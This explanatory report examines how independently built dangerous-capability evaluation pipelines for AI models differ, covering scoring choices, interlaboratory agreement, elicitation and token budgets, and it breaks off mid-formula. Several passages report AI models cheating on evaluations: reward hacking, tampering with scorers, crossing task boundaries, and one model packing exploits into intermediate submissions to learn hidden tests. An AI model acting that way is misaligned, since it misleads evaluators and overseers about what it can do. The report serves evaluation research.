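# Comparing Independently Built AI Evaluation Pipelines Across Developers

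## What an evaluation pipeline is and what can be compared

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests, usually before release, and government institutes and independent testing organisations run their own. Each team has built its own testing setup, so two teams that test the same model for the same ability can report quite different scores.

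The scores matter because developers base decisions on them. Many developers have published safety policies that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve such policies in 2025. Developers use test results to judge how close a model is to these thresholds. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adopts a definition under which a test should warn the developer before a model reaches the dangerous level, while there is still time to add safeguards, limit the release or cancel it. A pipeline that scores models too low defeats that purpose. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised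 protocols and tools", but El Filali and Bedar point out that it offers little guidance on what those are.

### From a prompt to a number

An evaluation pipeline is everything used to produce a model's score: tasks, prompts, tools, budget, scoring and aggregation. An invented cyber task, modeled on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, illustrates these parts. In those tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, a model searches for a hidden "flag" within set limits.

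The team sets up a simulated network of three computers. One runs a web page with a flaw in its login form, and another holds a file containing a secret string, the flag. In the prompt, the team tells the model that it may attack only these three machines and asks for the flag. A language model only produces text, so a harness carries out its commands. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the network and feeds the output back, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of, say, 200 commands. The result is a transcript, the full record of what the model received and did on one attempt.

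In the scoring step, a small program called a parser searches the submission for the secret string, or flag. A judge, a language model that grades another model's output, reads the transcript to check that the model stayed on the three machines. Suppose the team runs ten attempts and the model submits the right flag in six. The judge finds that in two of those six, the model read the flag from a configuration file that the team had mistakenly left on the computer running the harness, without breaking into anything. The score is 60% if the team counts those two attempts as successes, 40% if it counts them as failures, and 50% if it excludes them and divides four by eight. The team then averages this score with those from its other tasks and compares the average with a threshold.

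The same choice changed the result of a real evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual method. It rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, when it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of the three estimates. It still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

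### What the model does and how the team counts it

The input setup is the part of a pipeline that shapes what the model does. It consists of the prompts, worked examples, sampling settings (which control how random the model's word choices are), harness and budget. The evaluator structure turns outputs into a score. It consists of the answer parser, scoring rule, rubric, judges and the method of combining their verdicts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into more parts but makes a similar separation between prompts and an "operational context" of tools, settings and budget, and evaluators and metrics. It also distinguishes evaluators, who grade a model's outputs, from annotators, who write the answer key beforehand. The answer key affects only the scoring, so it belongs to the evaluator structure. The tasks belong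 to neither part, because changing them changes what is being measured.

A choice belongs to the evaluator structure if it changes how the model's behavior is counted rather than what the model does. A team that has saved every transcript can test this by checking whether it could change the choice and work out the new score from those transcripts, without running the model again. METR's three estimates pass this test because all three came from the same runs. The two parts do interact, though. METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, and a model that never cheated would have got the same estimate under all three rules.

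Some choices are harder to classify. A limit on output length belongs to the input setup because it cuts the model off, but how the team treats the cut-off answer is a counting rule. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, faced both issues when it tested open models through different hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Some hosts cut responses off below the limit that Epoch AI had requested. Others had limits too low for the test, because OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for a proper run. In that experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers. For its public results, it normally resolves the errors before it reports a score. These two counting rules each make sense for their purpose, but they would give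 different scores for the same model.

A rule that stops a run after 200 commands is also part of the input setup. The evaluator structure can include a similar rule that lets the model continue but gives credit only for flags it finds within the first 200 commands. The two rules give the same score as long as the model does not know about the limit. If the prompt announces the limit, the model may hurry or skip slow steps, so the transcript of an unlimited run no longer shows what a limited run would have contained. Rules that stop a run when the model does something forbidden are harder to handle, because a detector inside the harness has to do a judge's job during the run and decide whether an action was forbidden. If the detector stops a run wrongly, rescoring cannot recover the rest of the attempt.

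Some harnesses check an answer before submitting it and have the model try again if the check fails. This check is part of the input setup rather than scoring, because it changes what the model does next. If the check comes from the final scorer, any change to the scorer also changes the model's behaviour, and the model can use the feedback to learn how the scoring works. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

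On multiple-choice questions, a team can also score a model without having it generate text, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token after the question. El Filali and Bedar describe this method as efficient and easy to reproduce, but liable to favour models that happen to suit the format of the test. A model scored this way cannot reason in writing before answering, so switching from text to probabilities changes both the input setup and the evaluator structure, and a team cannot tell which change moved the score. To change only the scoring, a team can let the model write out its reasoning, record the probabilities at the point where it names a letter, and compare the most likely letter with the one it wrote.

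### One pipeline or many, one model or many

Most published comparisons put many models through one pipeline. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a large example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the test items itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. This tests behaviour rather than capability, but the models are compared in the same way. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Among the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2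 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The wide gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, on the same scenarios and under the same definition of cheating, is good evidence that the models differ on this test, but much weaker evidence that 0.8% describes GPT-6.2 Astra anywhere else. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a cheating benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least of all the models, at 11%, and the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, was at 39%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the same Claude model has a much lower rate, 4.1%, yet ranks behind at least two OpenAI models. The tasks, the prompts or the definition of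 cheating could each account for the difference, and readers can't tell which from either table of results.

Running many pipelines on one model addresses that problem directly. Because the model stays the same, any spread in scores comes from the pipelines or from chance. Several government institutes made an early attempt at this in a 2024 pilot. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Teams therefore have to repeat their runs before interpreting a gap between pipelines. Even then, a low score may only mean that one team put less work into elicitation, which is adjusting the input setup to bring out the model's capability.

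Testing a single model also cannot show whether a pipeline that scores it low would score every model low. It may not, because the effect of a pipeline may depend on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Checking whether a pipeline scores all models low requires running many pipelines on many models. The scores below, in per cent, are invented.

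| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Pipeline B | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Pipeline C | 40 | 55 | 30 |

Pipeline B scores every model 15 points lower than pipeline A. The two teams agree on how the models compare and differ only in how severe their tests are, so adding 15 points to B's scores would reconcile them. Pipeline C ranks Model Y above Model X, the reverse of A and B, so a constant correction can't reconcile it with the other two. A reader who saw only the column for Model X would miss this difference, because B and C both look a bit harsh there, and the row for pipeline A alone wouldn't reveal any disagreement. If the threshold for extra safeguards were 50%, team A would flag Model X, team C would flag Model Y, and team B would flag neither.

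OpenAI and Anthropic took a step towards such a grid in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety and misalignment tests on the other's public models. But the companies used different tests, and when tasks differ between pipelines, a gap between two scores may come from the tasks alone. A full grid on common tasks would remove that possibility. It still would not establish which pipeline is right, since all of them could agree and be wrong. For that, teams need to calibrate their evaluators against cases with known answers.

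### What "independently built" means

Agreement between pipelines is more informative the more separately the teams built them. An independent evaluation usually means one by an organisation with no stake in the result, and critics doubt that many evaluation teams qualify. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's published conditions for independence overlook recent employment at a developer and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says it changed no conclusion as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Gray Swan says in *Latest News* that Anthropic and OpenAI use its platform, and its tracker ranks both companies' models.

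Ties like these can give a team a reason to slant a result. Whether two pipelines are independently built is a separate question, and concerns whether they are likely to share errors. Pipelines are independently built to the extent that the teams chose their tasks, prompts, harness and scoring without copying one another or drawing on a common source. Teams can do this even if they have the same funder, and being rivals doesn't guarantee it.

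Almost every team borrows part of its pipeline. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, ran many of its models in a ready-made harness from Inspect, an open-source library of evaluation software. Sharing a harness saves work and makes results easier to repeat, but if the harness handles some tool badly, every team that uses it will underrate the same models in the same way. METR had a guide from OpenAI on setting up the company's own Codex harness for outside assessors. The guide may well help a tester get the most out of the model, but it is still borrowed from the developer. Public tasks carry a different risk. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, or the answer key has a mistake in it, the scores of every team using those tasks shift together, and the teams' agreement looks like independent confirmation.

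Shared judges are the most misleading case, because they can raise agreement between teams without making either team more accurate. Suppose a judge gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 10% of transcripts. Two teams using different judges with this error rate, whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 82% of transcripts (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). Two teams using the same judge, if it always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, will agree on 100% and be wrong together on 10%. Agreement between two different judges probably falls somewhere between these extremes, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Judges can also be biased. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test, because such judges tend to rate that family's output more highly.

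Checking an evaluation method against a different kind of method is more informative than checking it against a similar one. Gabor and colleagues looked for cheating with a judge, with held-out tests hidden from the model, and with a check for edits to the test files, and compared all three with human review. They found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the held-out tests added little, which they could not have established by comparing the judge only with a similar one.

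## How far independent teams agree on the same model

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for the variation between one team's repeated runs and the variation between teams. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines both in its international vocabulary. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one team repeats a measurement within a short time, using the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM allows the different systems to follow different procedures, but asks for a statement of what changed and what stayed the same.

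A team measures the repeatability of an AI evaluation by running its unchanged pipeline on the same model several times. The scores vary because the model's output is partly random and test environments don't always behave identically. Reproducibility also includes the variation caused by everything another team does differently. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* uses the term "intermediate precision" for a case between the two, where the procedure and location stay the same but the repeats are spread over a long time, and operators or equipment may change. A team that retests a model a month later with an updated harness is roughly measuring intermediate precision.

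Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, gives the arithmetic that chemists use:

$$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the standard deviation of one team's repeated results, $s_L$ is the spread between teams after subtracting that run-to-run noise, and $s_R$ is the reproducibility standard deviation, which combines them. Suppose three teams each test a model twice. Team A gets 58% and 62%, team B 48% and 52%, and team C 53% and 57%. Each pair differs by 4 points, which gives a run-to-run variance of 8. The team averages are 60, 50 and 55, with a variance of 25. Averaging two runs halves the run-to-run variance, so 4 of that 25 is noise. The between-team variance is therefore 21, and the reproducibility variance is 21 + 8 = 29, which gives a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Horwitz multiplies this standard deviation by 2.8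 to get the most that single results from two laboratories should differ 95% of the time. In this example that limit is 15 points, compared with 8 points for two runs by the same team.

Agreement between teams does not establish that any of them is right. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) distinguishes precision, the closeness of results to one another, from trueness, the closeness of their average to an accepted reference value. If three teams used the same broken parser, their scores could be very precise and still be wrong.

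AI researchers have been slow to adopt these practices. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued in *Metrology for AI* that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, and complained that papers routinely use one to compare two systems without reporting whether it is precise enough to tell them apart.

### Interlaboratory comparisons and z-scores

Laboratories estimate reproducibility through interlaboratory comparisons, in which an organiser sends portions of the same material to several laboratories and compares their measurements. Horwitz describes two versions. In a method-performance study, all the laboratories follow one written method, and the spread in results shows how consistent that method is across laboratories. In a laboratory-performance study, each laboratory uses its own method, so the spread also includes differences between methods.

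Medical laboratories take part in regular rounds of the second kind, known as proficiency testing. The organiser knows or estimates what is in the samples but doesn't tell the participants until the final report. Each laboratory then gets a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the value that the organiser has assigned to the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the organiser uses as its yardstick. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond ±3 calls for action, and anything between is a warning. If the assigned value were 95% and the yardstick 1 point, a laboratory reporting 91% would have a z-score of −4.

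In an AI comparison, the model serves as the sample. An open model should be ideal because every team can download identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but teams may still run it on different hardware or in quantised form, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, wanted to learn how to test jointly and accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The teams met weekly and documented their settings and prompts. The two benchmarks that all three ran were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions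 the passage doesn't answer, so a model can fail by inventing an answer.

The scores below are the institutes' own, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from them. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation, assuming the three teams are a random sample from a larger group whose scores are normally distributed.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
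|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 to 21 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 to 30 |

On GSM8K, all the teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason in writing before answering. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed the most, by 6.5 points. The three institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how the pipelines extracted answers from the model's text and in how long they let its reasoning run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

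Either fault can lower a model's score, because a parser that expects a bare number may miss a correct answer inside a sentence, and a tight length limit can cut the model off before it answers. Singapore's first result implied that the model got 10.1% of the problems wrong, and the corrected result implied 3.8%, so the pipeline had caused more than three-fifths of the model's apparent mistakes. The parser is part of the evaluator structure, and the length limit is part of the input setup. The Network did not report how many points each fault accounted for.

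On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The UK team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and the Singapore team gave it basic instructions and four examples. The US team gave no examples but had the model reason in writing, and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this benchmark. The US team's F1 score, which balances precision against recall, was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. The gap did not come from an error, so a joint search of the logs could not have closed it. Both scores can be right, because the UK team measured how the model does when someone just asks it, while the US team measured how it does after an effort to get the most out of it.

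The institutes corrected the GSM8K score, but for SQuAD2.0 they reported a distribution of scores across prompting strategies, which the Network found gave a fuller picture of the model's abilities and limits. An average of the three SQuAD2.0 scores, 77.8, would not describe any setup that anyone ran. The three scores also cannot show which choice mattered most, because the US team changed both the reasoning and the instructions.

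Whether a difference in method is an error or a different measurement depends on what the team meant to do. If Singapore had meant to test the model under a tight output limit, the points lost to that limit would have been a finding. The limit counts as an error because it interfered with the written reasoning that all three teams were trying to allow. Outsiders can judge this confidently only if the team wrote down its intentions before it saw any scores. The Network reached a similar view and listed pre-registration, in which a team commits to its methods in advance, among the steps that would help.

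### What three teams can establish

Each institute reported one score per test, so the standard deviations in the table are estimates of $s_R$. Splitting them into $s_L$ and $s_r$ would take repeated runs, which the Network did not report. It did report error margins of 0.3 to 0.6 points for the US and UK scores. For GSM8K, these match the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, so they appear to describe how much a score might have changed with different questions. All the teams used the same questions, so these margins are too large as estimates of run-to-run noise. Even if the noise were that large, it would account for only about 0.1 of the total variance of 22 on SQuAD2.0, so nearly all the spread there came from the teams' choices. The US result on that test was 82.7 ± 0.3, while another competent institute got 73.3, which is far outside the US margin.

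Three teams are too few to estimate the spread precisely, as the intervals in the last column show. With three results, the true standard deviation could be anything from about half the estimate to six times it. The interval for the repaired GSM8K scores even overlaps the one for SQuAD2.0. Horwitz requires at least eight laboratories, or five where eight are impossible to find, and normally at least five different materials. Eight laboratories would narrow the range to between two-thirds of the estimate and twice it. The pilot also tested only one model, which counts as one material, and the institutes weren't a random sample, since they worked together every week. The pilot does establish that the results from these particular pipelines differed by far more than chance allows.

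A z-score based only on the participants' own results would have been useless here. Measured against the mean and standard deviation of the three first GSM8K scores, Singapore's 89.9% has a z-score of −1.1, which looks satisfactory. An outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so the largest z-score possible among $n$ participants is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. That is 1.15 for three participants, and a score above 3 is possible only with at least eleven. A small group of AI evaluators would therefore need a criterion from outside the round, such as an agreed tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point around the average of the other two teams, Singapore's z-score would have been −5.7.

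The close agreement after debugging should also be discounted somewhat, because scores near 100% have little room to differ. A harder test would probably have spread the teams further apart. Even so, a small difference may remain between the UK team and the other two. The US and Singapore teams, which used the same worked examples, finished 0.2 points apart, while the UK team, which used different ones, scored at least 1.4 points below both. The examples may explain that gap, but one comparison isn't enough to tell.

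### Agreement after joint debugging

Singapore's corrected 96.2% is a better estimate of the model's ability than its original 89.9%, but it is weaker evidence that independent teams agree. The formulas for reproducibility assume independent results, which Horwitz defines as results not influenced by any earlier result on the same or a similar object. Singapore produced the corrected score after comparing its logs with those of two teams whose scores it already knew.

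Chemists allow this sort of repair. Horwitz recommends promptly consulting a laboratory that reports a suspect value, and much prefers finding the actual mistake to discarding the result on a statistical test. But people tend to look for mistakes behind the score that differs from the others, and to stop looking once the scores match. If the US and UK pipelines had shared a flaw that inflated their scores, Singapore's lower score would have been the accurate one, and Singapore might still have changed its code after a search for the cause of the gap. Nothing in the pilot suggests that this happened. A reader can confirm both faults from the transcripts, by checking whether the parser missed a correct answer or whether the text stops in mid-sentence. The best reason to trust the correction is that this check doesn't depend on anyone else's score.

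Singapore's score from before the debugging belongs in any estimate of how far teams agree when they work apart, while the later score helps to show why they disagreed. To confirm independently that the repaired pipeline agrees with the others, the teams would have to freeze their code and run it on another model or a new set of questions, without seeing one another's results until all had reported. The Network published both of Singapore's scores, so readers can see what the debugging changed. It moved on to AI agents in 2025, with exercises on cybersecurity and on data leakage and fraud.

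### The joint US and UK pre-release tests

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (the second since renamed the AI Security Institute) also tested two commercial models together in late 2024, before their release. They reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that came out in October (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes discussed methods and findings and published together, but they mostly ran different tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) repeated the official description of the Sonnet exercise as "separate but complementary tests".

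For cyber capabilities, the US team used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from professional-level hacking competitions, and the UK team used 47 challenges it chose itself, 32 of them private. For software and AI development, the US team ran a modified version of MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model, while the UK team ran its own collection of 14 task families. Both institutes tested biological capabilities, but only the US published results. The only dataset both used was HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Both tested Sonnet's safeguards with it, but they used different attacks, and the UK team graded whether the model complied while the US team graded the quality of its answers.

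The institutes did, however, share some of their equipment. Both followed the same basic agent design, and the US institute adapted Cybench and MLAgentBench to Inspect, which the UK institute had created, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. An interlaboratory comparison needs the opposite arrangement, with common samples and separate equipment. Dividing the work let the institutes run more tests in a short period of access, but they could not estimate the variation between them. It also left each team to catch its own mistakes. In the Sonnet test, UK staff noticed that the model had sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and they marked those attempts correct by hand. If they had missed the problem, there would have been no second set of scores on the same tasks to reveal it.

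Readers can still compare the institutes' rankings of the models, and the rankings conflict on o1. The cyber scores below are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Institute and tasks | o1 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| US, Cybench | 45% | 35% |
| UK, "technical non-expert" tasks | 79% | 90% |

o1 leads by ten points on the US tasks and trails by eleven on the UK tasks. The evidence for a reversal is thin, because the US gap amounts to four tasks and the UK gap to about three, and the UK team considered its difference to be within the margin of error. If the reversal is real, no constant correction can fix it, but the choice of tasks could explain it. The US team found that o1 solved everything the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. A set with less cryptography would not have given o1 that advantage.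 The comparison on the UK's harder "apprentice" tasks is unclear, because the report gives o1's score as 46% in one place and 36% in another.

For the o1 report, the US team published new scores for models it had already covered in the Sonnet report. The institutes did not set out to study measurement, but these scores are the reports' most useful evidence on it and give a rough view of intermediate precision. On Cybench, the team kept the same limit of 100 messages and ten attempts per task, and the average success rate per attempt changed by at most 3.3 points for each of the four models in both reports.

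Between the two rounds, the US team raised the message limit on MLAgentBench from 60 to 100 but cut the total time allowed for running tools from up to ten hours to two. On the eight tasks with scores in both rounds, the upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 58% to 49%. Its predecessor, a public model whose version did not change between the rounds, fell from 44% to 30%. The time cap is a plausible cause, since these tasks involve training models, although the team may have changed other things as well. The 14-point drop for the same model, on the same tasks and at the same institute, is larger than the widest gap between countries in the pilot. The reports' error bars do not include the effect of changing the agent's design, as the o1 report acknowledges.

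## What to hold fixed and what to tune for each model

A team comparing several models has to decide whether to give them all the same prompts, tools and budget. If it does, differences in how the team ran the models can't explain a gap between their scores. But a setup that suits one model may hold another back, so a model may fail at a task it has the ability to do. Elicitation addresses this by tuning the input setup to each model, though differences in setup could then explain a gap in scores. The 9.4-point gap between the UK and US teams on SQuAD2.0 in the 2024 pilot came from this conflict between using a common setup and tuning for each model.

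### Matching the setup to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) ties the choice of setup to the claim the team wants to support, and covers three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Appropriate setup |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
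| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance |
| A model's safeguards hold up | The strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount |

A low score in a shared harness can show that one model trails another in that harness, but not that it lacks the ability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure when a team makes a capability claim. The same reasoning applies to the safeguard row, since a test with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that carried a working bypass from one turn to the next.

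Capability thresholds require the first kind of claim, while rankings of developers' models require the second. A comparison across developers that also informs safety decisions needs both, so choosing one setup doesn't resolve the conflict.

In July 2026, the network of government institutes behind the 2024 pilot, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published guidance titled *Best Practice*. It separates generating outputs from evaluating them, much as this report separates input setup from evaluator structure. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, but how far to standardise generation depends on the purpose. For example, a team measuring what a model is capable of learns little from a prompt that works badly on that model.

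The rule about scoring is sound, because a more lenient grader doesn't make a model more capable. Identical scoring code can still treat models unequally if the parser misses correct answers from one model more often than from another. The team has to use the same standard for a correct answer for every model and check that its parser applies that standard to each model's style of output.

The guidance mostly covers question-and-answer tests. It leaves agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, to other documents, though the Network thinks many of its practices apply there too. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to give agents particular attention next. This gap in the guidance matters for dangerous capabilities because harness and budget affect agents most.

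### How a team elicits a capability

The team begins by choosing a target level of performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* ties this level to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources of the people who might misuse the model. A team worried about a lone novice might allow a standard harness and a few dollars per attempt, while one worried about a well-funded group would allow custom tools and a far larger budget. In guidelines from 2024, METR set the target above the model's performance as released, at whatever level someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work. It reasoned that thieves could fine-tune a stolen model and that users of a public one will try many approaches.

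Next the team runs a simple baseline on a few tasks and reads the transcripts. It then changes the prompt, tools, harness or budget, one change at a time where possible, and records what each change did to the score. METR sorts the failures that remain by how easily a team could fix them. Suppose the model in the invented cyber task from earlier fails 12 of 30 practice tasks:

- In five, it stops and waits for a human to approve its next command. METR calls this a "spurious" failure, because one added sentence in the prompt would fix it on almost any task.
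- In three, its summary of earlier work leaves out a password it needs later. METR calls this a "tradeoff", because longer summaries would help here but would use up the budget on other tasks.
- In four, it misunderstands the flaw in the login form. This is a "real" failure if the team makes an honest effort to fix it and can't.

Once the remaining failures look real, the team freezes the setup, ideally in a preregistered plan, and runs it on tasks that neither the team nor the model has worked on. If a spurious failure turns up in this final test, METR allows the team to fix it and rerun the task, or to count the attempt as a success. UK staff did the latter in 2024 when they gave credit for flags in the wrong format. Such repairs can add a lot to a score, so a team that compares models has to look equally hard for spurious failures in every model's transcripts.

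METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation. The most useful check in the guidelines is probably the last one, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's score. If the second team succeeds easily, the first team stopped tuning too early.

### Tuning and testing on separate tasks

The Network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

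- an exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which the team doesn't look at until tuning is over

A small calculation shows what goes wrong without the split. Suppose a team has 40 tasks and the model has a 50% chance of solving each one, whatever the prompt. The team tries 20 prompts on all 40 tasks and reports the best result. By chance alone, each prompt's score varies with a standard deviation of

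$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} = 0.079$$

or 7.9 points. The best of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the team will report roughly 65%. On 40 new tasks, the winning prompt would average 50% again. Another team that tried only two prompts would report about 54% for the same model, and the 11 points between the teams would reflect nothing except how many prompts each had tried.

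Prompts differ in quality, so part of the gain from tuning is usually real, but distinguishing that part from luck requires fresh tasks. Fresh tasks also expose a cruder kind of overfitting, where the team has written hints into the prompt that help only on the practice tasks. METR treats it as a warning sign when scores are much higher on the practice tasks than on the final ones.

When tasks are scarce, the split leaves few for the final test. The UK team's 2024 cyber tests had 47 challenges, so an evaluation set of 20–30% would hold 9 to 14, each worth 7 to 11 percentage points of the final score. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. A team with few private tasks would probably do better to tune on similar public ones and save all the private ones for the final test.

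### How the budget changes the score

AISI runs some of its cyber tests on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models completed this range with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

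OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on a cyber range by "up to 59%", with performance still rising at 100 million. OpenAI does not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A model that started at 30% would reach 48% if the gain is relative and 89% if it is in percentage points. A relative gain seems more likely, since 59 points on a 32-step range would mean about 19 extra steps. Either way, "up to" describes the model that gained most, and the estimates at large budgets come from few runs. For three of the models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

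AISI also estimated time horizons on its suite of shorter cyber tasks, at a success rate of 80% rather than METR's 50%. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time they take a person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model look unable to do them.

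Other subjects gain less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same harness and raised the budget well past the usual level on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
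| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains differed a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to a high starting point. On those same benchmarks, AISI reports a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, were flat from a low budget onwards. A team therefore can't correct a low-budget score with a standard multiplier and has to measure how each model's score on each test changes with budget.

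Feedback matters as well as budget in a long run. When McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 points if the harness reported whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points if it did not. The appropriate condition depends on the threat, because a hacker can see whether a login worked, while a novice in a laboratory isn't told which of ten suggested procedures is correct.

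### Why a rising score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues plot each model's score as a curve over the number of tokens used:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

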